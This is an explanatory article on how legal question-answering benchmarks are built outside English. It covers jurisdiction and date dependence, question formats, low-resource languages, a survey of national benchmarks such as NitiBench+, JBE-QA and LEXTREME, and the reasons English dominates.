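# Legal question-answering benchmarks beyond English: how they are built, why few exist, and what model scores on them show

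## What a legal question-answering benchmark measures

Legal question answering (legal QA) means answering questions about what the law is or how it applies to given facts. A benchmark for it has a fixed set of questions, an agreed answer to each, and a rule for scoring a system's replies. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and to estimate how far a lawyer or a tenant can rely on what a model writes. Broader collections, such as the English-language LegalBench, mix question answering with other legal tasks.

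In a 2023 UNESCO survey, 40 percent of the judges, lawyers and other legal staff who replied had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), who cite the survey in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, add that almost all the evidence on how reliable these tools' answers are comes from English-language questions about United States law.

### A question needs a country and a date

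The question "How long does a tenant have to contest an eviction notice?" can't be answered without knowing the country and the date of the notice. Suppose that in Norland, an invented country, section 12 of the Tenancy Act allowed tenants 30 days until the end of 2024 and has allowed 15 days since, while Sudland, also invented, has always allowed seven. The answer "30 days" is then right for a Norland notice from March 2024, but wrong for one from March 2026 and for any notice in Sudland.

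A jurisdiction is a country or region with its own body of law. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) draws 6,853 questions from a database of American eviction law, each about one of more than 50 jurisdictions. A few legal questions, such as what a plaintiff is, have the same answer across jurisdictions, but most do not, and a model can fail by giving a rule that is correct only in another jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (2026) tests for this error by pairing one legal problem with the differing rules of several jurisdictions. It uses "jurisdiction confusion" as one of the errors for designing wrong options.

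The correct answer to a legal question depends on the date as well as the place. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai court decisions, describes a case in which a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed an old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings, so a model that applies the current text will wrongly answer that the sister was entitled to the money.

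Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts with the law as of September 2026 and found that about half cite at least one provision that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67 percent. Where an amendment had changed only the wording, models scored the same with the old text as with the new. The researchers also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only ten date every question, and none grades models on which version of the law they used.

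Where to find the answer to a legal question depends on the legal system. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a code is a statute that sets out a whole field, such as civil or criminal law, in one ordered text. Precedent is the body of earlier court decisions that later courts follow. In civil-law countries, which include Colombia and most of continental Europe, lawyers look first to the code. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, decisions of higher courts bind lower ones and are themselves a source of law. Mixed systems draw on both traditions, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) describes Nepal's system as mixed.

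An answer key is harder to write when the legislation doesn't settle the question. If an act says only that a tenant must object "promptly", and judges have worked out over decades what that means, somebody has to find and read the cases. When the act does settle the question, the answer key can cite one line.

### The formats

The same point of law can appear in four formats. Each version below concerns a Norland tenant who received a notice in March 2026.

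| Format | The eviction question | Agreed answer | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | The tenant has 30 days to contest the notice. | False | 50% |
| One correct option | How long does the tenant have? (A) 7 days (B) 15 days (C) 30 days (D) 60 days | B | 25% |
| Several correct options | Which statements are correct? (A) The tenant has 15 days. (B) The period starts on receipt of the notice. (C) The tenant must first pay the disputed rent. (D) The landlord may shorten the period. | A and B | about 7% |
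| Written answer | The notice arrived on 3 March and the tenant objected on 20 March. Was the objection in time? Give reasons. | No. Under section 12 the period ended on 18 March. | no fixed figure |

The 7 percent is one in 15, because four options allow 15 selections of one or more and only one of those is right. The usual scoring rule for this format is strict accuracy, the share of questions on which the model selects every correct option and no wrong one.

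Changing a question's format can change a model's score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. The American eviction database contained questions with several correct answers, and Zheng and colleagues split each of these into yes-or-no questions, one per option, because other kinds of reply are harder to mark. A model that judges four of a question's five options correctly scores 80 percent on the split version but zero on the original under strict accuracy.

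The first three formats also put the right answer in front of the model, which only has to recognise it. A written answer is closer to what a client would want, but much harder to mark. A reply might reach the right conclusion but cite a section that does not exist, or reason carefully from the old 30-day rule. The marking scale has to set how many points each fault loses. *NitiBench+* uses the Thai Bar Council's 0-to-10 scale, which gives an answer with the wrong verdict at most four points, however good the reasoning.

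Three language models, called model judges, grade the answers there. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites evidence that such judges are least consistent in languages with little digital text.

### What the model may read

In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. In a supplied-law test, the relevant statute or article comes with the question. For the Norland tenant, the prompt would include section 12, so the model would not need to know any Norland law, but it would still have to read the number 15 and, in the written version, count forward from 3 March.

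Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested six models with and without the relevant law on 150 questions about Bangladeshi law, half in Bangla and half in English. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, got 76.7 percent right with no law supplied and 94.0 percent when the prompt held the governing section among four others from the same act. Its score fell to 79.3 percent when the researchers replaced the governing section with another from that act, so most of the gain came from the governing section rather than from having more legal text. A score with the law supplied depends heavily on how well the model reads. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the six, scored 28.7 percent without the law and 27.3 percent with it.

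Outside a test, the right section of law has to be found. This is usually done through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of legal texts and gives passages to the model before it answers. The search can return the wrong passage. Wagle and colleagues searched 10,265 decisions of Nepal's Supreme Court for the one decision that answered each of 100 questions. Keyword search over short passages ranked the right decision first for 91 percent of the questions. The best of three programs that compare texts by meaning did so for 75 percent.

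Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran the same 500 Thai questions in all three settings. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), scored 3.66 out of 10 from memory, 4.57 with a search tool and 5.16 with the court's own sections in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1, which led their ranking in November 2026, scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with search. Gemma's score varied by 1.5 points across the settings, so two published scores are comparable only if they come from the same setting.

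### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would produce. The human baseline is the score that people, such as exam candidates or lawyers, get on the same questions.

Suppose a Norland benchmark has 200 questions with four options each. A model answers 130 correctly, law graduates average 140, and guessing would get about 50. The model's accuracy is 65 percent, the human baseline is 70 percent and the chance level is 25 percent. The model has therefore covered (65 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 53 percent, of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. On 200 true-or-false questions, where the chance level is 50 percent, the same accuracy would cover only (65 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 30 percent. The graduates' five-point lead is also uncertain, because with only 200 questions, chance differences in which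 questions were picked can move a score of 65 percent by almost seven points either way.

Benchmark builders can lower the score a model would get by guessing. Mahadi and colleagues asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and gave credit only when the model answered correctly every time. This lowers the chance of getting credit for a question by random guessing from 25 percent to 0.39 percent.

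A human baseline is a fair comparison only if the people and the model were tested under similar conditions. For example, graduates who can consult the statute book are a poor comparison for a model in a closed-book test. A pass mark is not a human baseline, because it is the score examiners require and doesn't measure how well candidates perform.

### Low-resource languages and poorly documented law

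Someone building a benchmark in a language other than English may have too little text in that language, too little material about the law, or both. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch and Somali. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali had 18 million. But Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the main catalogues of language datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

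They used those two measures to sort languages into six classes. Wikipedia pages are a proxy for raw text, and catalogue entries are a proxy for labelled datasets, to which people have added correct answers or categories. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) restates the classes in plainer words and gives Nepali as an example of class 1.

| Class | Digital data | Languages | Examples |
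|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled datasets | 222 | Nepali, Telugu |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | 28 | Indonesian, Urdu |
| 4 | Much raw text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Hindi |
| 5 | Dominant online presence and heavy investment | 7 | English, Spanish |

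*MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, classifies languages in classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

By that measure, Chinese is not low-resource. Mandarin is in class 5, and *MMLU-ProX* (2025) ranks Chinese first for resources among 28 languages other than English. Arabic is also in class 5, but that label fits Modern Standard Arabic, the written form in which Arab states publish their laws. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of recorded speech, lists Egyptian Arabic in class 3. A tenant in Cairo who types a legal question the way she speaks is therefore using a variety with much less data than the one her country's laws are written in.

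Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of computational-linguistics papers and found it or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *INCLUDE* (2024) rates Nepali "mid". The classes are rough, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for measuring raw text by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia. Massoud and Ahmadi's index, which also counts models, benchmarks, grammars and dictionaries, mostly keeps the classes in the same order but shows wide differences within them.

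Even if they are rough, the classes correspond to differences in model performance. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) gave five models the same passages in English and in 16 target languages and asked the same questions about them. Scores were about 17 percent lower outside English, and the drop tended to be larger in the lower classes.

For a benchmark builder, a legal system is poorly documented when its statutes and judgments are hard to obtain in machine-readable form, or when hardly anyone has made datasets from them. Nepal has both problems, and Nepali is also a class 1 language. Wagle and colleagues describe Nepal's legal texts as fragmented, poorly digitised and full of archaic terms, and they found no standard benchmark to work with.

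Spanish is a well-resourced language (class 5), yet an earlier review cited by Manrique and colleagues found no dedicated Spanish-language legal QA benchmark for Latin America. Their Colombian benchmark addresses that gap. Mainland China has both a well-resourced language and many legal benchmarks. Of the 53 benchmarks in the *NitiBench+* audit, 15 concern its law, while none concerns Colombia's or Nepal's.

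China's abundant legal material is not necessarily useful for benchmarks in other places that use Chinese. Taiwan has its own statutes, so *TW-LegalBench* (2026) had to draw its 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations. A language can also have more legal documentation than its overall ranking suggests. *MMLU-ProX* places Thai sixteenth of its 28 languages, but *NitiBench+* uses a corpus of 394,943 dated texts that covers every version of every section of Thai statute law. That corpus is unreleased, so another team would have to assemble it again.

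## Which legal benchmarks exist and why most are in English

### The English benchmarks that set the pattern

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combines seven existing English datasets into one legal benchmark. It follows the design of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two general tests of English comprehension. In six of the seven datasets, the model sorts texts into categories. For example, it is given the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and predicts which articles of the European Convention the state violated, or it classifies a US Supreme Court opinion into one of 14 subject areas. Other datasets use EU legislation, contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the terms of service of online platforms.

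Only CaseHOLD is framed as question answering. Each of its roughly 53,000 items is an excerpt from an American judgment that cites an earlier case. The excerpt omits the short summary of what the earlier court ruled, which the model must pick from five options.

LexGLUE covers American law, EU law and European human rights law, and mostly measures how well a model labels documents. It dates from when models such as BERT had to learn each task from labelled examples, so every dataset includes 5,000 to 60,000 training examples.

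*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) was designed for newer models, which can attempt a task from an instruction and a handful of examples. It has 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some tasks were reformatted from older datasets. Lawyers and legal scholars wrote the others, choosing skills they thought useful in practice or interesting to test.

The tasks cover six types of legal reasoning. Four of them follow the steps by which American lawyers usually describe their work. Guha and colleagues illustrate these four with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells mostly in Texas, has its head office in California and runs a factory in Florida. Issue-spotting means recognising that a federal court has to decide where BusinessMart's principal place of business is. Rule-recall means knowing that the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that a company's principal place of business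 is where its senior officers direct it. Rule-application means noticing that BusinessMart's chief executive and board work in California, and rule-conclusion means answering "California". The other two types are interpretation, such as reading a contract clause, and rhetorical understanding, such as working out what purpose an argument serves.

The *Hertz* rule does not apply in a Colombian court. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lean towards US federal law and that none is in a language other than English. A few tasks go beyond US federal law, including a set of questions on citizenship laws in different countries.

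Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) is a public leaderboard that the evaluation company updates as new models come out. On 13 October 2026 it listed 151 models. Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56 percent, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. The fiftieth model scored 83.76 percent, less than five points behind the leader. Vals AI calls the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that the total score barely separates the best models. Models have more room to improve on some individual skills. The best reach about 92 percent on issue-spotting, but the top score for rhetorical analysis is 84 percent.

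One sample question on the site is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, but two of the models shown cited Rule 5. A high score on such questions is evidence that a model can answer questions about American law in English, but it gives little basis for predicting how well the model would answer a legal question from a tenant in Cairo.

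### What LEXTREME's 24 languages cover

The best-known attempt to extend this kind of test beyond English is *LEXTREME*. To build it, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) searched the research literature from 2010 to 2022, found 108 papers that might describe a suitable legal dataset, and kept 11 datasets in 24 languages. None of them is a question-answering dataset. In some, the model classifies a document or sentence, for example by whether a Swiss court approved or dismissed an appeal. In the others, it marks names and similar items in a legal text.

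LEXTREME also covers many more languages than legal systems. Two of its datasets consist of EU legal texts, which exist in all the official EU languages. According to Niklaus and colleagues' list of jurisdictions, 14 of the 24 languages, including Latvian and Spanish, appear only in those two datasets. A Latvian score therefore measures how well a model labels the Latvian version of EU law, not Latvian statutes or judgments. The national material comes mainly from Brazil, Germany, Greece, Romania and Switzerland, along with COVID-19 measures from several other European countries.

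The selection rules excluded non-European languages. The researchers justify this by saying that China has its own large legal research community, which would gain little from multilingual models. That is a reason to leave out Chinese, but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

Much the same researchers also assembled *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023), a collection of legal text for training models, which has no questions or tasks. It contains 689 gigabytes from 17 jurisdictions, again in 24 languages of the EU. Neither collection includes Arabic, although almost 500 million people speak it, by the estimate in *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025). *ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) cites *MultiLegalPile* when it notes that Arabic is missing from influential multilingual legal datasets. *ALARB*'s own 13,344 commercial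 cases came from the website of the Saudi Ministry of Justice, so a shortage of Arabic legal text can't be the reason.

### Legal benchmarks in other languages

Whether a benchmark tests knowledge of the law depends on the task. A model can classify a Norland judgment about an eviction notice as civil or criminal without knowing any tenancy law, but it needs the relevant rule to say how long the tenant had to object. The table below counts only the second kind of task as QA.

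Most benchmarks built from court records test labelling. *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses a sample of 2,000 decisions from Ukraine's court register to test whether models can identify details such as the type of case, the form of the judgment and the provisions cited. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) applies the same tasks to decisions from five more countries. Korea's LBOX OPEN, one of the datasets in the survey *Computational Law* (2025), combines judgment prediction with summarising. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) covers Swiss law and adds search and text generation. China's *LAiW* (2023) includes legal consultation among its tasks.

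Questions for QA benchmarks often come from examinations. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) uses ten years of the Japanese bar examination. *TUSI* (2026) pairs Iranian bar questions with questions that clients asked lawyers. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) includes law among several fields of Indian professional knowledge.

| Country | Language | Benchmark and year | Type | Format, size and material | Source |
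|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Bangla, English | Unnamed, 2026 | QA | 150 multiple-choice questions, some from bar examinations | Mahadi and colleagues |
| Colombia | Spanish | Unnamed, 2026 | QA | Questions on Colombian law | Manrique and colleagues |
| India | Hindi, English | BhashaBench V1, 2025 | QA | Questions in four fields, one of them law | *BhashaBench V1* |
| Iran | Persian | TUSI-Bench, 2026 | QA | Client questions with the governing articles; multiple-choice bar questions | *TUSI* |
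| Japan | Japanese | JBE-QA, 2025 | QA | 3,464 true-or-false items from the bar examination | Cao and colleagues |
| Morocco | Arabic | MizanQA, 2025 | QA | Multiple-choice questions from law examinations | Alzubaidi and colleagues |
| Nepal | Nepali | Unnamed, 2026 | QA with retrieval | 100 questions on Supreme Court decisions | Wagle and colleagues |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | ArabLegalEval, 2024 | QA | Generated multiple-choice questions, official FAQs and translated LegalBench tasks | Alzubaidi and colleagues |
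| Switzerland | German, English | LEXam, 2025 | QA | Law-school examinations | Ovcharov |
| Taiwan | Chinese | TW-LegalBench, 2026 | QA | 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations | *TW-LegalBench* |
| Thailand | Thai | NitiBench+, 2026 | QA | Written answers on court decisions; 500 questions in the model comparison | Akarajaradwong and colleagues |
| China | Chinese | LAiW, 2023 | Mixed | Legal consultation, judicial reasoning and other tasks | *LAiW* |
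| China | Chinese | LexEval, 2024 | Mixed | Existing datasets and newly written tasks | *Computational Law* |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | ALARB, 2025 | Mixed | 13,344 commercial cases; verdict prediction and choice of the applicable article | Abu Shairah and colleagues |
| Switzerland | Five languages | SCALE, 2023 | Mixed | Court decisions; classification, search and text generation | *One Law, Many Languages* |
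| South Korea | Korean | LBOX OPEN, 2022 | Classification and summarising | Court decisions | *Computational Law* |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian | UA-Legal-Bench, 2026 | Classification | 2,000 court decisions, five tasks | Ovcharov |
| Czech Republic, France, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland | Five languages | Multi-Legal-Bench, 2026 | Classification | Court decisions, two to four tasks per country | Ovcharov |
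| EU, Brazil and several European states | 24 languages | LEXTREME, 2023 | Classification | 11 datasets of legislation, judgments and contracts | Niklaus and colleagues |

The list is not complete. Ovcharov also cites benchmarks in Portuguese and Vietnamese, and mainland China alone accounts for 15 of the 53 benchmarks in the *NitiBench+* audit. Judged by the number of benchmarks, the field is hard to describe as overwhelmingly English, though it usually is described that way. English is most clearly ahead in the collections that other researchers reuse and the tests they use to compare new models.

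Some claims to be first are also too broad. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov writes that no earlier benchmark covers Polish, Czech or Lithuanian legal text, but LEXTREME covers all three. Ovcharov also presents *UA-Legal-Bench* as the first legal benchmark for a civil-law jurisdiction that uses the Cyrillic alphabet. LEXTREME includes Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, but its Bulgarian texts are EU law, so the claim can hold if it refers to national law. Cao and colleagues call JBE-QA the first comprehensive benchmark of Japanese law for language models. Earlier Japanese datasets exist but deal mainly with the Civil Code, so this claim depends on the word "comprehensive".

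### Where searches found no legal benchmark

Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no legal QA benchmark in Amharic, Swahili, or Nigerian or South African languages, and none on Kenyan law. The searches would have missed benchmarks published only in a local journal or on a university's website.

General benchmarks for African languages exist, and some are large. *AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 languages with tasks such as topic classification, reading comprehension and mathematics, but it has no task on the law of an African country. It includes translations of MMLU, a general English test whose law questions mainly concern American and international law. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) uses a smaller version of AfroBench with 14 languages and seven tasks, none of them legal. Every model in that report scored higher in English than it did on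 average in the African languages.

One possible reason for the gap is the language of education. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) uses questions translated from English and notes that many subjects in African countries are taught only in English or French. *Where Are We?* (2025), which combines 30 public datasets, traces the shortage of data to national language policies. Neither paper examines law, but if a law faculty in Nigeria sets its exams in English, researchers will have no exam questions in Yoruba to collect.

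A similar search for Kazakh, Uzbek and other Central Asian languages returned only general work. *Saidzoda-CA-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026), a search model for four of these languages, uses hundreds of thousands of questions that a language model wrote from encyclopedias, news and web pages. Such a dataset can help a program find a passage about a topic, but it contains no lawyer's answer about the effect of a statute.

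A search for legal benchmarks in Indonesian, Malay and Filipino also found only general tests. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) covers 20 languages of Indonesia with six tasks, from reading comprehension to questions on culture. *Batayan* (2025) has eight Filipino language tasks. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, 2023) has 14,981 questions, but they come from school and university entrance exams and do not cover professional law. Elsewhere in South-East Asia, there are legal benchmarks in Thai and Vietnamese. The searches did not include Khmer, Lao or Burmese. For Burmese, there is older, indirect evidence of a gap. *XTREME-UP*, a general benchmark of 88 under-represented languages including Burmese and Swahili, has no legal data, according to *One Law, Many Languages*.

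### Open statutes and judgments

Researchers can build a benchmark only from legal texts they can obtain, and English-speaking countries publish a lot of them. English makes up more than half of the words in *MultiLegalPile*, and court decisions make up more than half of the text. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the large share of court decisions to good public access, especially in common-law countries.

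The English share of MultiLegalPile also reflects how it was compiled, by adding sources as they were found rather than aiming for completeness. One of these sources, Pile of Law, supplies 292 of the 689 gigabytes. It is an existing English corpus, mainly from the United States, so English material was already packaged for reuse as well as more open.

Ukraine is the clearest counterexample to the idea that English-speaking countries lead because their judgments are open. Its register holds 99.5 million decisions published since 2006, according to Ovcharov, even though Ukrainian makes up only 0.5 percent of mC4, a widely used collection of web text. *Multi-Legal-Bench* describes a later, larger corpus of 165 million decisions from 20 jurisdictions, 81 percent of them Ukrainian.

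In the same project, Ovcharov left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which might be expected to come first, because their records lacked structured labels such as the type of court or the subject of the case. France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania each had enough labels for at least two tasks. Germany did not qualify because its field for the subject of the case was empty.

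Open records help explain why so many non-English benchmarks test classification. A register supplies judgments with labels such as "civil" or "criminal", so a researcher can produce thousands of test items without consulting a lawyer. Registers don't include questions from people such as tenants, paired with checked answers. *TUSI* describes this problem for Persian, where earlier datasets had either artificial questions generated from statutes or answers copied from legal forums without being prepared for testing. The first benchmark built from Ukraine's register was also a labelling benchmark.

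Poor access to legal texts is still a serious obstacle in some countries, such as Nepal, where the texts are scattered and badly digitised. But it can't explain why English has more benchmarks than, say, French or Dutch.

### Copyright and privacy

Rules on reuse affect which datasets end up in a collection. For LEXTREME, Niklaus and colleagues excluded any dataset that was not public or had no public licence. They don't report how many they excluded, or in which languages, so the rule's effect on the balance between languages is unknown.

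*MultiLegalPile* took a more permissive approach to licensing. Where sources stated no licence, as many did not, Niklaus and colleagues assumed they could use them for training, since the publishers were usually courts and other public bodies, and copyright does not usually protect legislation and judgments. The same reasoning would apply in many non-English-speaking countries, but it would not necessarily cover textbooks, commentaries or questions that a private company wrote for exam courses.

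Protecting privacy adds work to building a legal benchmark, but it did not prevent *ALARB* from being built. Its Saudi judgments often contained details that could identify the parties, so Abu Shairah and colleagues used a language model to remove these details, then checked random samples by hand. None of these papers compares privacy law in English-speaking countries with privacy law elsewhere, and without such a comparison there is little reason to think that privacy rules favour English.

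### The cost of lawyers' time

Someone with legal training has to write the questions or at least check the answers. Guha and colleagues say legal annotation was so expensive that earlier benchmark builders had to either make an "extraordinary financial investment" or use a source that already had labels. For *LegalBench*, they recruited contributors instead. The paper has 40 authors, many of them from law schools, and the legal professionals among them designed tasks.

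Some expert-checked tests are small, which fits this account. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), professional lawyers rated models' answers to 50 questions. For *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), Thais, Kennedy and colleagues worked with human rights lawyers in several parts of the world, and their pilot covers only the right to water. But that pilot is in English, so high costs are not limited to other languages. Cost gives English an advantage only if English-language projects can find more money or volunteers.

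The cost of building a benchmark is also falling. Models of the BERT generation needed thousands of labelled training examples, while current models need a few or none, so the same budget can go into test questions. Language models now do part of the drafting too. For the bar questions in their Bangladeshi benchmark, Mahadi and colleagues gave a model each question with its official answer and had it find the section of law that governs the point and four others to serve as distractors. This leaves less work for a lawyer, though someone still has to check that the model chose the right section.

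### Who builds benchmarks, and for whom

*LegalBench* is largely an American project. Most of its authors worked at US universities, and the acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Office of Naval Research, an Army research laboratory, Stanford programmes and technology companies. Lawyers who practise or teach American law naturally contributed tasks about American law. Guha and colleagues knew about the skew and invited contributions from other jurisdictions.

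Location explains much less about *LexGLUE*. Chalkidis and colleagues worked in Copenhagen, Hamburg, Athens and Sheffield as well as in Chicago and Stanford, and several could have drawn on Danish, German or Greek law. They chose English because it "makes experimentation easier for researchers across the globe", and hoped to add other languages later. A Greek dataset, for example, would be useful mainly to people who read Greek. Each group that chooses English for this reason adds to the stock of English material.

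Their rules on size may have had a similar effect. They left out very small datasets, such as those with fewer than 5,000 documents, for two sound reasons: simple models learn badly from little data, and small test sets give unstable scores. But that standard would have excluded JBE-QA, which has 3,464 items, and a country with one bar examination a year needs a long time to produce 5,000 questions.

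Local institutions' entry into the field is the best evidence that funding and staff matter. *ALARB* comes from a Saudi university and a Saudi company. Alzubaidi and colleagues, at a research institute in Abu Dhabi, surveyed more than 40 Arabic benchmarks, and their section on law describes two, both from 2024 or later. Work on Arabic benchmarks was thus well under way before it extended to law. China supports the same explanation, since it has a large research community and many legal benchmarks, even without counting those in the multilingual collections.

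### The tests that researchers report

A benchmark gains influence when model developers publish their scores on it. The *LegalBench* leaderboard makes this easy, because anyone with a new model can compare it with 151 others.

*LawInstruct* (2024), a study of how to adapt language models to legal work, first tried the multilingual benchmark LEXTREME. Many LEXTREME tasks required marking names in a text, which is awkward to score when a model replies in sentences. On others, with hundreds of possible labels, the models did little better than chance unless they were trained for that specific task. *LawInstruct* therefore reported results on LegalBench and MMLU, both in English.

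One team rejected LEXTREME because of its format, not its languages. LEXTREME appeared just as models that write answers were replacing models that assign labels, and the English alternative already suited the newer kind. One team's choice doesn't establish what commercial developers such as OpenAI or Google report, but it shows that adding languages to an old type of test may not be enough to get it used.

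### Copies of English tasks

Many benchmark builders start from an earlier design. *LexGLUE* follows SuperGLUE, and Niklaus and colleagues say that *LexGLUE* strongly inspired LEXTREME. Thais and colleagues adopted *LegalBench*'s division of legal reasoning into steps, but replaced the conclusion with proposed remedies because human rights workers more often have to recommend a response than give a verdict.

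A benchmark can copy another's design without copying its questions. For example, a researcher can use the steps of *LegalBench* to write new questions on Moroccan law, and the result will test Moroccan law. *ArabLegalEval* copied both the design and some of the questions. It generated new questions from Saudi official documents and took others from government FAQ pages, but it also included machine translations of *LegalBench* tasks, which legal experts then checked. The translations add legal questions in Arabic, but not questions about the law of an Arab country.

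Copying therefore can't explain why English led in the first place, and as LEXTREME shows, it has also helped spread benchmarks to other languages. Copying instead affects what the benchmarks contain. Translating an existing English test is cheaper than commissioning lawyers to write a new one, and questions about American law can end up replacing questions about local law.

### Examinations as a source of questions

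Legal questions with reliable answers also exist in languages other than English, so the dominance of English needs another explanation. Many states have for years examined future lawyers, judges and officials, and their examination boards have already paid experts to write the questions and settle the answers. JBE-QA takes its questions from Japan's bar examination, and the much larger TW-LegalBench draws on Taiwan's official examinations. UA-JudgeExam uses Ukraine's examination for judges. A QA dataset based on China's national judicial examination existed before *LexGLUE* appeared.

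Japan started even earlier, with COLIEE, a competition on Japanese law that began in the 2010s and that Chalkidis and colleagues singled out in their 2021 survey of legal question answering. According to *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), COLIEE dealt mainly with civil law and concentrated on finding the right article and deciding whether it supports a statement. Full examination questions came later, with the JBE-QA dataset in 2025. Its examinations go back to 2015, so for most of that decade the questions existed but still had to be collected and prepared.

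Multiple-choice examinations with a published answer key are the easiest to turn into a benchmark. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. That examination includes a written test, so an examining committee had to mark the models' work, which again required experts' time. Answer keys can also have gaps. The instructions that Mahadi and colleagues wrote for the Bangladeshi bar questions account for items that the examiners had cancelled.

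## Collecting questions from a country's own law

Suppose a team in Norland wants to test how well chatbots answer tenants' questions. The work follows much the same order wherever the questions come from.

1. Fix the scope. The team chooses the country (Norland), the field (tenancy law), a cut-off date for the law (1 January 2026) and the intended user (a tenant with no legal training).
2. Choose a source of questions that suits this user.
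3. Extract the items. Each question needs its answer and any facts that the original gave elsewhere, such as a case description that several exam questions share.
4. Have lawyers check the questions and answers against the text of the law.
5. Remove questions that rest on repealed law, or give them a date. An undated question with the answer "30 days" has to go, but it can stay if it mentions a notice from March 2024.
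6. Record the governing article for each question, in this case section 12 of the Tenancy Act.
7. Decide how many questions the test needs. If the source has too few, the team returns to the second step.

Skipping the sixth step saves time at first but creates more work later. If section 12 changes again, a team that recorded the articles can find the affected questions with one search, but a team that didn't will need a lawyer to reread the whole set.

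The main sources test different things and fail in different ways.

| Source | What it tests | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bar and judicial examinations | The rules and legal terms that a new lawyer should know | Old papers reflect old law, and models may have seen the published answers in training |
| Questions from the public to lawyers | Finding the rule that applies to a client's own account of the facts | Answers may be wrong, out of date or without a citation |
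| Questions that lawyers write | Whatever the team wants to test | Lawyers' time costs money, and a few authors' habits can shape the whole set |
| Questions that a model generates | Any provision the team selects, including recent amendments | Some contain legal errors, and others don't depend on the rule they should test |

The table leaves out translated questions, which keep the law of the country they came from.

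### Examination questions

Japan's Ministry of Justice publishes past bar examinations online. To make JBE-QA, Cao and colleagues downloaded the multiple-choice papers from 2015 to 2024. A typical question lists several statements on one topic, and the candidate picks the option that correctly marks each as true or false. The researchers turned each statement into a separate true-or-false item and dropped 52 questions they couldn't split this way. Of the 3,464 items, 1,998 concern the Civil Code, 811 the Penal Code and 655 the Constitution.

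In one item, a man who lives alone burns down his own insured house for the payout, and the model must decide whether he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. He is guilty, because Japanese courts treat a building as uninhabited if only the arsonist lives there, and Article 115 of the Penal Code treats an owner who burns an insured building as if it belonged to someone else. All 26 models in the study got this wrong. Examinations are good at testing legal terms that don't have their everyday meaning.

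Cao and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses true statements or accepts false ones. Random guessing would score 0.488. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on and four solved examples in the prompt, scored highest, at 0.861. The best open-weight model was Swallow-3.3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama with extra training on Japanese text, which scored 0.731. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

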